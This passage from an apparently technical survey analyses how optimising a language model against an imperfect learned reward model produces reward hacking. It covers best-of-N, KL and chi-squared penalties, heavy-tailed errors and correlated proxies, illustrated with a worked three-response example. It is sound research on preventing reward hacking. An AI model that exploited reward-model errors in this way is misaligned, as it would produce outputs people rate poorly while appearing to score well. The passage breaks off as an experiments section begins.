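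A developer can also build the pessimism into the surrogate. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train an ordinary reward model on human comparisons, then repeatedly run best-of-N against it and lower the scores of the winning responses relative to responses from a reference policy. A second term in the loss keeps the reward model consistent with the comparisons, which stops the scores from falling everywhere. Training can easily lower the score of a response like C because it seldom appears in the comparisons.

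On a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using a pessimistic reward model raised the share of best-of-N summaries that beat the human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward model with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The policy moved far from the reference and still performed well, so distance alone does not make a policy bad. The theoretical guarantee has the usual limit that it compares the method only with policies whose responses the comparison data cover.

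### Best-of-N looks better when the goal is to win comparisons

The case against best-of-N changes if the aim is a high win rate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines the win rate as how often people would prefer the method's response to one from the reference policy, with a tie counting as half. It also uses pairs to measure the surrogate's error, q, which is the probability that the surrogate disagrees with people about which of two reference responses is better. In the example, the surrogate gets a pair wrong when exactly one of the two responses is C, so q is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02.

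They prove that best-of-N's win rate falls short of any chosen policy's by at most about N·q, plus a term for good responses that a batch of N is likely to miss. Both terms involve a factor of log(1/q). No other method can improve on the best choice of N by more than a logarithmic factor.

This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, since the two results concern different losses. A response wins a comparison whether it is slightly better than the alternatives or a hundred times better. Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier lower bounds depend on rare responses with very high scores, which barely affect the win rate. They also show that a small q does not guarantee a small loss in average human score. Their result therefore leaves open how large that loss can be, except when scores are only 0 or 1 and the two measures agree up to a constant factor.

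A win-rate target doesn't make a large N safe either. In the example, best-of-10 has a win rate of 68% against the reference policy, but best-of-100 has 28%. Sriraman and Block propose a simpler remedy than the chi-squared one. Their method draws N responses, keeps the top 1/M of them by surrogate score, and returns one of those at random. However large N is, no response can become much more than M times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With M = 2 and many samples, the example's policy gives B 98% of the time and C 2%, for a human score of 0.686. With M = 100 it always gives C. The developer still has to choose M, but extra samples no longer do damage.

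They also show that the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate. So the optimal method depends on whether a developer cares about how much better the responses are or only how often they win.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(b·r̂). At b = 0 this is the reference policy, and as b grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. If b is fixed and N grows, it approaches the KL-penalised policy with λ = 1/b. At b = 10, the example's human score therefore approaches the 0.493 found earlier for λ = 0.1, whereas under ordinary best-of-N it falls to zero.

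Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, bound how far this method falls short of always giving the response people rate highest. They first convert each score to a percentile among the reference policy's responses. They then measure the error as

T_b = (1/b)·log E_ref[exp(b·(r* − r̂)²)]

For b near zero this is the mean-square error, and as b grows it approaches the square of the largest error. Their bound is

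√T_b·(√C* + √Ĉ) + 2·√(½·log(1 + (Ĉ − 1)/N)) + log(C*)/b

where C* is 1 divided by the reference probability of the responses people rate highest, and Ĉ is the same for the surrogate. For the example these are 2.04 and 100, the familiar coverage figures. The middle part disappears as N grows and the last part is the price of not choosing greedily. For ordinary best-of-N, the last part is zero but the largest error takes the place of √T_b.

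Smoothing therefore reduces the error but makes the choice less decisive, and Aminian and colleagues find that it gives a smaller bound than ordinary best-of-N only under certain conditions. If the surrogate is perfect, ordinary best-of-N has the better bound. Neither bound is much use in the example, because both are far above 1, the largest possible loss. With raw scores in place of percentiles, and assuming unlimited samples, the bound is 8.5 for soft best-of-N at b = 10 and 11.4 for ordinary best-of-N. At b = 10, √T_b is already 0.73, because the exponential gives C's error so much weight.

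Aminian and colleagues tested the method on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, using a small language model and up to 256 samples. An AI judge supplied the "true" harmlessness score. Ordinary best-of-N kept improving as N grew when the reward model was strong, but got worse at large N when the reward model was weak. Smoothing reduced that decline, though the differences were small, with all the scores for the weak reward model between roughly 0.48 and 0.52.

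### Low test error can guarantee low regret, but how low?

The results so far assume coverage. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask which data would make a low test error a sufficient guarantee. They measure error as the average of |r̂ − r*| over the data, divided by the range of the true reward. They measure regret as the trained policy's shortfall from the best policy, divided by the difference between the best and worst policies, so it runs from 0 to 1. A data distribution is safe for an error level η and a regret level L if every reward model with error at most η leads to a policy with regret below L.

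One encouraging theorem states that if the data give every possible action in every situation some positive probability, then for any L above zero there is an η small enough to make the distribution safe. To prove this for a single prompt, suppose optimisation picks a response with regret of at least L. The surrogate must score that response at least as high as the best one, so its errors on the two add up to at least L times the reward range. If every response has a probability of at least p_min in the data, the average error is at least p_min·L. Any η below p_min·L is therefore safe.

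Unfortunately, p_min is tiny for a language model. In the example it is 0.01, and the surrogate's error is 0.01/0.7, or about 0.014. That error is too large to rule out the worst possible result, which does occur in the example. If some response has a probability of one in a trillion, the argument works only if the average error is below one in a trillion. Lukas Fluri's own summary of the paper gives the general version for tasks with many steps, where the required error is also proportional to the smallest probability in the data. The formula is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof would improve it only slightly.

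The discouraging theorem first fixes η, the limit on the surrogate's average error. A data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and everything that policy does has a total probability below η under the distribution. A surrogate can then match the true reward everywhere else and overrate only what the bad policy does. Its average error stays within the limit, but optimising it selects the bad policy.

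The two theorems are compatible because they fix the data and the error in a different order. For any given data distribution, there is an error small enough to be safe, but for any given error, some distribution makes it unsafe, provided the task has a bad policy the data can neglect. If at least 1/η bad policies have no actions in common, no distribution makes the error safe, because none can give all of those policies enough probability. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that can phrase the same harmful answer in so many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, that training data can't cover them all.

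A penalty for leaving the reference policy doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove that, if the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised objective with the true reward, a small enough error guarantees lower regret than the reference policy's. The trained policy therefore improves on the reference policy, but the gap may still be large. They also prove that, for any fixed penalty weight, the data are unsafe whenever the responses of a worst possible policy are too rare in them. With a stronger penalty, those responses must be rarer for this result to apply.

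The same holds for the standard recipe of a reward model trained on comparisons plus a KL penalty. If every prompt has a bad response that the reference policy gives rarely enough, that policy's own samples are unsafe training data. Suppose λ = 0.1, true scores lie between 0 and 1, and the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a response that people score at 0. If the surrogate scores that response at 2.4, the response will make up at least half of the trained policy's output, yet this adds only 0.0000024 to the surrogate's average error under the reference policy. The surrogate's score must be above the range of human scores for this to happen, because at this λ a score of 1 would give the response a share of at most about 2%.

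All of these are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad surrogate fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that surrogate. Fluri calls the results weak evidence that current techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use, and leaves open how many failures seen in practice these results explain.

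## Does a KL penalty keep the gap small?

A strong enough KL penalty keeps the gap small with any surrogate, because neither policy can move far from the reference policy. But a penalty that strong rules out most of the improvement that developers train for. With a weaker penalty, the gap depends on the surrogate, and the accuracy needed to keep it small rises exponentially as the KL weight λ falls.

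The table shows the three-response example at five penalties.

| λ | J*(π*) | J*(π̂) | Gap | Share of C under π̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.568 | 0.562 | 0.006 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.590 | 0.579 | 0.012 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.644 | 0.600 | 0.044 | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.685 | 0.493 | 0.192 | 28.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.699 | 0.076 | 0.623 | 89.1% |

At first, weakening the penalty helps both policies. The surrogate-trained policy reaches its best human score, 0.600, at a λ of about 0.21. When λ is below about 0.116, it scores worse than the reference policy, which scores 0.543.

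The change is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on 1/λ. C's surrogate score is 0.3 higher than B's, so training multiplies C's probability relative to B's by exp(0.3/λ). That factor is 1.8 at λ = 0.5, 20 at λ = 0.1 and 403 at λ = 0.05. B starts out 49 times as likely as C, so C becomes more likely than B somewhere between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.05.

By the same arithmetic, C can make up more than half of the trained policy's output even when it is rare under the reference policy. The reference probability required is about 2.5% at λ = 0.1, 0.12% at λ = 0.05, and one in 7 million at λ = 0.02. In the last case the surrogate's root-mean-square error is below 0.0004, yet the gap is 0.35.

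### An exact formula for the gap

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the gap exactly. Write w for the ratio π/π_ref, as before. Its average over the reference policy's responses is 1, so any policy's improvement in human score is

E_ref[w·r*] − E_ref[r*] = Cov_ref(r*, w)

where the covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Subtracting this expression for π̂ from the one for π*, and filling in the exact solutions for the two policies, gives

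gap = Cov_ref( r*, w*·[1 − exp(e/λ) / E_π*[exp(e/λ)]] )

Here w* is π*/π_ref and e is the surrogate error. The fraction in the brackets is π̂/π*, the factor by which the surrogate's errors change each response's probability. At λ = 0.1 the denominator is 1.39. The surrogate has no error on A and B, so the factor for both is 1/1.39, or 0.72. For C it is 22,026/1.39, which makes C almost 16,000 times as likely as it would be after training on human scores.

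The formula doesn't require a trained model, so a developer could estimate the gap at any λ before training, using human and surrogate scores for a sample of the reference policy's responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested similar estimators, which used a reward model's own scores to predict how much training would raise the reward. Fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough, though small values of λ needed more. But if the sample misses C, the estimated gap is zero.

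The paper describes the damage from surrogate error as growing exponentially as λ falls. This is true of the probability ratios but not of the gap, which levels off because it can't exceed the difference between the best and worst human scores (0.7 in the example).

### Turning the human score into the surrogate gradually

Another way to see where the gap comes from is to add the surrogate's error a little at a time. Let r_t = r* + t·e, so that t = 0 is the human score and t = 1 is the surrogate. Let π_t be the policy that a KL penalty of fixed weight produces from r_t. Then

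log π_t = log π_ref + r_t/λ − log Z_t

and differentiating with respect to t gives (e − E_π_t[e])/λ. Each response thus becomes more likely when its error is above the current policy's average and less likely when it is below. The human score therefore changes at the rate

dJ*(π_t)/dt = (1/λ)·Cov_π_t(r*, e)

and adding up the changes from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

gap = −(1/λ)·∫₀¹ Cov_π_t(r*, e) dt

An error does harm to the extent that it is larger on responses that people rate lower. The covariance is taken under the current policy, so it can start close to zero and become large later. In the example at λ = 0.1, a surrogate that scored C at 0.5 would lower the human score by only 0.002. Scoring C at 0.9 would reduce it by 0.086, and scoring C at 1 reduces it by 0.192, so more than half of the loss comes from the last tenth of the error.

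The formula also explains why the gap at a fixed λ can be negative. If the surrogate is twice the human score, for example, training on it has the same effect as halving λ. The error then equals the human score, so their covariance is the variance of the human score, which is never negative. Every step along the path therefore raises the human score or leaves it unchanged.

Comparing the policies under the same KL limit removes this effect. No policy that stays as close to the reference as π* has a higher human score than π*, so the gap cannot be negative when both policies have the same limit. In the example at λ = 0.1, the surrogate-trained policy has a KL divergence of 1.072. A policy optimised on human scores under that limit would always answer B, with a KL divergence of only 0.713 and a score of 0.7. The gap under the same KL limit is therefore 0.207, slightly more than the 0.192 at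 equal λ.

If the surrogate is within ε of the human score everywhere and human scores run from 0 to 1, the covariance is at most ε/2. The gap is then at most ε/(2λ), without the extra KL term in the 2ε bound.

### How accurate must the surrogate be?

When only the average error is small, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that

|gap| ≤ (W/λ)·σ*·ε

where σ* is the standard deviation of the human score over the reference policy's responses and ε is the surrogate's root-mean-square error over the same responses. W is a limit on how many times more likely any policy along the path can make a response. The main text of the paper leaves W/λ as an unspecified constant, but the appendix gives

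W = min( exp(2B/λ), 1/p_min )

for scores between −B and B, with p_min the smallest reference probability of any response. Scores between 0 and 1 become scores between −½ and ½ after subtracting ½ from everything, which changes no policy, so for them the exponential is exp(1/λ).

The bound needs no separate assumption about coverage, because the penalty limits how far any response's probability can rise. At any fixed λ, the gap shrinks to zero as the surrogate's average error does, though this need not hold for a policy that always chooses the top-scoring response.

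The size of the constant is the problem. The table gives the accuracy the bound requires to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, using the example's σ* of 0.159 and the exponential form of W.

| λ | exp(1/λ)/λ | Largest allowed root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 0.043 |
| 0.2 | 742 | 0.00085 |
| 0.1 | 220,000 | 0.000003 |
| 0.05 | 9.7 billion | 0.00000000006 |

In the example, 1/p_min is only 100, which helps at small λ, but the bound is still 15.9 at λ = 0.1, even though no policy can lose more than 0.7. For a language model, 1/p_min is so large that the exponential is usually smaller.

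Part of this is slack in the proof. At λ = 0.1, the coverage bound from the previous section, with its KL correction, limits the gap to 0.38. However, that bound uses the trained policy's coverage, which a developer learns only after training. Before training, the developer still knows that coverage is at most exp(1/λ) for scores between 0 and 1. The loss on the penalised objective is then at most 2ε·exp(1/(2λ)), where the exponential factor is only the square root of the one in W. The one-in-7-million version of C shows that no proof can remove the exponential.

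### How many human labels does this take?

The results so far apply to a given surrogate. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, ask how many human judgements a developer needs to fit a good enough surrogate. They measure the loss on the whole penalised objective, and this loss equals λ·KL(π̂‖π*).

This loss is much less sensitive to small errors in the surrogate than the gap in human score is. The objective is flat at its maximum, so a small move away from π* barely lowers it. Zhao and colleagues show that the loss is at most 1/λ times the surrogate's mean-square error on the responses of a policy trained on some blend of the true and estimated scores. A loss that depends on the square of the error falls to about a quarter when the error halves.

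The gap in human score is roughly proportional to the surrogate's error. In the example at λ = 0.1, a surrogate that underrates every response by 10% gives a loss of 0.00025 on the penalised objective and a gap of 0.0048. If the surrogate underrates by 5% instead, the loss falls by about three quarters, to 0.00006, but the gap falls by only about half, to 0.0022.

In earlier analyses, guaranteeing a loss of at most δ took on the order of 1/δ² labels. Zhao and colleagues reduce this to the order of 1/(λδ) when δ is small, and prove that no method can do better in general. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this would mean 10,000 labels instead of a million, ignoring constants and a factor for the number of candidate reward functions.

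In the first stage of their method, people score responses from the reference policy, and the developer fits a reward function to the scores and trains an intermediate policy on it. In the second stage, people score responses from the intermediate policy, and the developer refits the reward function to both sets of scores and trains again. The running example shows why this works. At λ = 0.1, people who score 100 responses will see C about once if the responses come from the reference policy and about 28 times if they come from the surrogate-trained policy.

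The first stage has to bring the error below about λ on every response. Sampling alone cannot establish this, so the proof assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class of functions. It also assumes that two functions in the class can differ greatly on a rare response only if they differ measurably on common ones. A coefficient D² measures how poorly the reference policy's responses reveal such differences, and the first stage needs on the order of D²/λ² labels. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, D² can be as small as roughly d for a well-chosen reference policy. If two functions in the class can differ on C alone, D² is 100 in the example, and it would be a million if C had a probability of one in a million.

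Zhao and colleagues consider it an advantage that their result adds D² to the number of labels needed for high accuracy, whereas earlier bounds multiplied that number by a coverage factor. With comparisons instead of numerical ratings, both stages need exp(B) times as many labels, where B is now the range of the reward. For a range of 10, exp(B) is about 22,000.

The saving from 1/δ² to 1/(λδ) also disappears if the developer cares only about the human score. For scores between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality bounds the gap by √(δ/(2λ)) when the loss is δ. Guaranteeing a gap of at most g this way requires δ = 2λg², so the number of labels is again on the order of 1/g².

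### Averaging several surrogates

Developers can also reduce error by training several reward models and averaging their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) as the number of surrogates, n, grows. They assume that scores are bounded and that the surrogates are drawn independently and satisfy an unbiasedness condition, under which errors on each response average out to zero.

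The proof is short. When independent errors have an average of zero, the errors of two different surrogates contribute nothing to the mean-square error of the average. What remains is σ²/n, where σ² is the expected mean-square error of a single surrogate. The root-mean-square error is then at most σ/√n on average, and the previous bound turns this into

E|gap| ≤ (W/λ)·σ*·σ/√n

The bound still contains the constant W/λ. With the example's figures at λ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, it guarantees a gap below 0.1 only when n is above 25,000.

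Real ensembles can improve much faster than that. Suppose each surrogate in the example scores C at either 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average score is the correct 0. At λ = 0.1, the expected gap is 0.096 with one surrogate and 0.012 with four. With four, the full damage occurs only if they all overrate C, and a smaller overestimate does much less harm because of the exponential.

But if every surrogate scores C at 1, their average is also 1, and the gap stays at 0.192 for any n. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that they assume there is no such systematic bias and leave it to future work. The assumption is also hard to satisfy at the ends of a scale. If surrogate scores can't go below 0, the scores of a response that people rate at 0 can average 0 only if every surrogate scores it at exactly 0. This matters because the worst responses are at that end, and they do the most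 harm when a surrogate overrates them.

### Comparisons may not determine the scores that matter

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also argue that the usual way of fitting reward models does not control the error in their bound. Suppose the responses to a prompt fall into two groups, such as answers that used web search and answers written from memory, and people compare responses only within a group. Adding any constant to all the scores in one group then leaves the Bradley–Terry fit unchanged.

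The surrogate in the running example could arise this way. If people compare A with B but never compare C with either, a score of 1 for C fits the data as well as a score of 0, and more comparisons between A and B would not change that.

The paper concludes that developers need a new kind of reward modelling, in which people also report how strongly they prefer one response to another. This goes further than the example supports. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, enough comparisons between the two groups would determine the difference between them, leaving only one harmless constant undetermined for the whole prompt. However, these comparisons are hard to collect for a response like C, which people rarely see.

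### What a small KL divergence guarantees

A developer can also ask for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the surrogate at all. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses a known inequality for scores that are sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, which means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Applied to the human score, it says that for every policy

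|J*(π) − J*(π_ref)| ≤ σ·√(2·KL(π‖π_ref))

A score between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition with σ = ½. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 from the reference therefore has a human score within 0.1 of the reference's, however bad the surrogate is. Applying the inequality to both π* and π̂ bounds the gap. In the example, human scores span 0.7, so σ is at most 0.35, and the bound is 0.22 at λ = 0.5.

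The same inequality limits improvement, so a tight KL limit that prevents large losses also prevents large gains. The inequality also soon stops being informative. At λ = 0.1, the bound on the gap is 0.87, more than the largest possible loss. Monteiro Paes and colleagues traced the trade-off on their safety task up to a KL divergence of 9.14, at which the inequality would allow a score between 0 and 1 to change by 2.1.

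They also replace the inequality with an exact result for the optimal policy. Training on a score raises that score by λ times the sum of KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π). In the example, training on human scores at λ = 0.1 raises the human score by 0.142, while the square-root formula gives an upper bound of 0.36.

Mroueh also carries the inequality over from the surrogate to the human score. For best-of-N with a surrogate that is within ε of the human score everywhere, the improvement in human score is at most

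σ·√(2·(log N − (N − 1)/N)) + 2ε·v

where σ now describes the surrogate's scores and v is a number below 1 that depends on N. At N = 10, v is about 0.70. A similar result for KL-penalised training subtracts a term for how much the surrogate overrates responses as the policy moves away from the reference.

Both results are upper bounds on improvement, but an upper bound on the gap requires a lower bound on the surrogate-trained policy's human score. In the example at λ = 0.1, the result for KL-penalised training correctly limits the improvement to at most 0.198, but it doesn't rule out the loss of 0.050 that actually occurs.

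### Heavy-tailed errors

Most of these results assume that scores are bounded, or at least that very large ones are extremely rare. A reward model's last layer can output any number, so neither is guaranteed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study surrogates with heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

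Under these conditions a policy can reach an enormous surrogate score while barely moving from the reference. Take all the responses with a surrogate score above some high threshold t, and raise their total probability to c/t. Since each of them scores more than t, this adds roughly c or more to the average surrogate score. If q(t) is the probability of such responses under the reference policy, the KL divergence is about

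(c/t)·log( (c/t) / q(t) )

Suppose the goal is to add 10 points and q(t) = 1/t³, a heavy tail. With t = 10,000, the policy gives these responses a total probability of 0.001 and has a KL divergence of about 0.02. With t = 1 million, the KL divergence is about 0.0003. If q(t) = exp(−t) instead, the KL divergence stays close to 10 however high t is.

People score the heavy-tailed policy almost the same as the reference. If human scores lie between 0 and 1, moving 0.1% of the probability changes the average score by at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Despite the name, the policy can't be much worse than the reference, because its KL divergence is tiny. But it is no better either, so the gap is the entire improvement that training on human scores would have produced.

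Training might not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other policies also have a very high surrogate score. They think it more likely that the surrogate score and the KL divergence would both grow without limit, with an uncertain effect on the human score. They consider the bad outcome likely when a developer caps the KL divergence or keeps adjusting λ to hit a target. Once the surrogate score is large, making rare errors more extreme raises it while adding little KL divergence, so there is little pressure for training to use the limited KL divergence on better answers.

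A model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its scores can't strictly have a heavy tail. In practice, the failure depends on whether the scores become large enough before the tail ends. Clipping the surrogate to a fixed range prevents this failure, but it can create another if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore very large gains and losses if its rewards were clipped. Bounded scores also don't prevent the failure in the running example, where every score lies between 0 and 1.

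### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion (Starling 7B-alpha). They gave the models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also had Starling score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal rather than heavy-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random text were heavy-tailed.

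Random samples reveal little about extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling rates as highly as possible. The best sequence they found did not score high enough to exploit. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, but its average surrogate score would be less than 0.03 higher than Llama's.

This was weak evidence even in 2024. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. It also measured the surrogate's scores, not their errors, though Kwa and colleagues argue that heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the results may not apply to current reward models.

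### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the human score, and human scores have no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the human score without limit. The path formula shows why. The penalised policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r*/λ)·exp(e/λ), so if r* and e are independent under the reference policy, they remain independent under the penalised one. Their covariance is then zero along the whole path, and the gap at any fixed λ is zero, provided the average of exp(e/λ) is finite.

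The error still adds to the KL divergence. Suppose human scores and errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. At the same λ, the surrogate-trained policy then has the same human score as π* but twice the KL divergence, because half of its divergence comes from shifting towards larger errors. If both policies are limited to the same KL divergence, the surrogate-trained policy achieves about 71% of the improvement that training on human scores would.

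Independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues think it doesn't hold for real reward models. In earlier experiments, true scores eventually fell as optimisation against a reward model continued, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors may have features people dislike.

The weaker condition that the error averages zero at every level of human score is not sufficient, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. Human scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The surrogate is exact for human scores outside the range from −1 to 1, but inside that range it adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Suppose we keep only responses above some surrogate threshold and raise the threshold indefinitely. Responses inside the range with a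 large positive error become far more common than responses whose human scores are above the threshold, so nearly all the responses we keep have human scores between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues state that the average human score of the kept responses tends to 0, but it actually tends to 1, because responses with human scores near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass. Either way, raising the threshold fails to select the responses people rate highest, even though the surrogate scores those responses correctly.

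## What does a correlation with human scores guarantee?

A correlation can guarantee that a policy trained on the surrogate beats the reference policy, but only when the surrogate score rises by more than a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This guarantee does not bound the gap, because a policy can beat the reference policy and still score far below one trained on human judgement.

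### Correlated surrogates and reward hacking

In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan base their assumption on how developers choose surrogates in practice. The designer of a traffic controller might reward average speed, because in ordinary traffic journeys are shorter when speeds are higher. They therefore require only that the surrogate and the true score have a positive correlation ρ over the reference policy's behaviour. Outside that behaviour, the two may differ by any amount.

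Reward hacking then means that optimising such a surrogate produces a policy with a lower true score than the reference policy. The correlation requirement rules out trivial cases such as the negative of the human score. Training on that makes the policy worse, but nobody would mistake it for a reasonable proxy.

In the three-response example, the human and surrogate scores have a correlation of 0.80 under the reference policy, with standard deviations of 0.159 and 0.156. The surrogate still gives its highest score to C, the response people rate lowest. Always answering C and best-of-100 both count as reward hacking because their human scores are below the reference policy's. Best-of-10 also has a gap, but it doesn't count as reward hacking because its human score is above the reference policy's.

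A small mean-square error implies a high correlation. If the error is at most a fraction ε of the human score's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. In the example, ε is 0.01/0.0253, or about 0.40, so the correlation is at least 0.60.

### The theorem

For any policy π that never does anything the reference policy never does, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

[J*(π) − J*(π_ref)] / σ* ≥ (1/ρ)·( [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_ref)] / σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) )

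- The left side is the improvement in human score, in units of σ*, the standard deviation of human scores under the reference policy.
- The first term in the large brackets is the rise in surrogate score, in units of the surrogate's own standard deviation σ̂.
- χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from π_ref, which equals the coverage C(π) minus 1.
- The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of the surrogate's variance that the human score doesn't explain. It is zero for a perfect correlation.

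The proof starts by rescaling both scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, which gives Z and Ẑ. The difference Ẑ − ρZ then has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to π can raise the average of this difference by at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²). The rest of the rise in the average of Ẑ must come from ρZ, and dividing by ρ gives the theorem.

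A policy that always answers B has a χ² of 1.04 and raises the surrogate score by 0.94 standard deviations. The penalty is 0.61, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least (0.94 − 0.61)/0.80, or 0.41 standard deviations. This equals 0.066 in human score, while the true improvement is 0.157.

A policy that always answers C raises the surrogate score by 2.87 standard deviations, but its χ² is 99 and the penalty is 5.97. The theorem allows a loss of 3.87 standard deviations, which is more than the largest possible loss from the reference policy, so it gives no guarantee for this policy.

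For a given χ², a worse correlation lowers the maximum guarantee, despite the factor 1/ρ. The guarantee can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ. For a policy with a χ² of 1, that limit is 0.50 standard deviations at ρ = 0.8 and 0.15 at ρ = 0.3.

A developer can train on the right-hand side directly by maximising Ĵ(π) − σ̂·√(1 − ρ²)·√χ². In the example, the resulting policy gives B 94.7% of the time and C 5.3%. Its guaranteed improvement is 0.082 and its actual human score is 0.663.

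### From improvement to the gap

To turn this guarantee into a bound on the gap, the developer has to know how much a policy could improve on the reference policy. In the example, the best possible score is 0.7, which is 0.157 above the reference policy's score. Subtracting the guaranteed improvement of 0.082 gives a bound of 0.075, while the true gap is 0.037. A developer who knows only that scores can't exceed 1 has to use 0.457 instead of 0.157, which gives a bound of 0.375. Laidlaw and colleagues state the result for a reference policy that is already close to optimal, which no policy could improve on by much.

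For methods that ignore the surrogate's scale, such as best-of-N, the coverage argument gives a direct bound. The best straight-line prediction of the human score from the surrogate score has a root-mean-square error of σ*·√(1 − ρ²). It ranks responses exactly as the surrogate does, so optimising it gives the same policy, and

gap ≤ σ*·√(1 − ρ²)·(√χ²(π*) + √χ²(π̂))

For the top-scoring response in the example, this bound is 1.05, slightly tighter than the 1.14 from the mean-square error but still more than any policy could lose.

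### When the guarantee is always empty

For every correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task where some policy improves both scores but the theorem never guarantees an improvement. In one version, two thirds of prompts have a good response and a bad one, and the reference policy picks between them at random. People and the surrogate both score the good response at 1, but people score the bad one at −1 and the surrogate scores it at 0. On the other third of prompts, people score every response at 0 and the surrogate scores every response at −1.

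The surrogate is wrong about which prompts get better responses, which lowers its correlation with human scores to 0.5, and at that level the theorem guarantees nothing. But no policy can change the prompts, so optimising the surrogate still picks the good response every time and raises the average human score from 0 to 0.67.

In this case, the remedy is to subtract each prompt's average from both scores, which raises the correlation to 1 without changing any policy's improvement. The theorem then guarantees the full 0.67. A reward model may also correlate well with people mostly because both give higher scores on easy prompts, and such a correlation is little evidence that the model can choose between two responses to the same prompt.

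### Why chi-squared works where KL does not

Suppose training raises a response's probability from p to a much larger q. This adds about q·log(q/p) to the KL divergence and q²/p to χ². Under a fixed correlation, the surrogate's error on that response can be as large as a constant times 1/√p, and this error can add a constant times q/√p to the policy's average surrogate score. The added amount is proportional to the square root of the χ² term, so a penalty proportional to that square root grows as fast as the possible error in the average score.

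KL divergence grows much more slowly than χ². If training raises the probability of a response from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but χ² is 100. At a correlation of 0.8, the surrogate can overrate that response enough to raise the average surrogate score by 6 standard deviations with no improvement in the average human score. KL divergence therefore can't replace χ² in the theorem. When scores are bounded, a KL penalty does limit the gap, but with the exponential constants of the previous section.

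The drawback is that χ² can be very large when a policy moves far from the reference policy. It was about 190 million in the earlier example of a 200-token response. At that value, even with a correlation of 0.99, the surrogate score would have to rise by more than 1,900 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed anything. The theorem is therefore most useful when the reference policy is already capable.

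Huang, Zhan and colleagues also proposed a χ² penalty in 2024, in a method called chi-squared preference optimisation. It trains the policy directly on preference data, without reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. *Correlated Proxies* describes that work as mainly theoretical.

### Penalising where the agent ends up

For an agent that takes many steps, the theorem uses the policy's occupancy, which is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The usual KL penalty in language-model training instead compares the probabilities of actions in each state. For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the two are equivalent.

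Two policies with similar action probabilities can spend their time in very different states, because small changes accumulate. Suppose an agent almost always starts in a good room and has a 1% chance at each step of entering a bad room that it can't leave. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends half its time in each. Raising the chance to 2% produces a KL divergence of only 0.004 at each step, but cuts the time in the good room to a third. If the surrogate reward is higher in the bad room, training can favor this change. Laidlaw and colleagues use this construction to prove that no penalty in a very broad class based on action probabilities can guarantee improvement.

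Occupancy is harder to measure than action probabilities. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a second network to distinguish the current policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the occupancy ratio, and ORPO subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the reward.

### What happened in experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested four simulated tasks and a chatbot:

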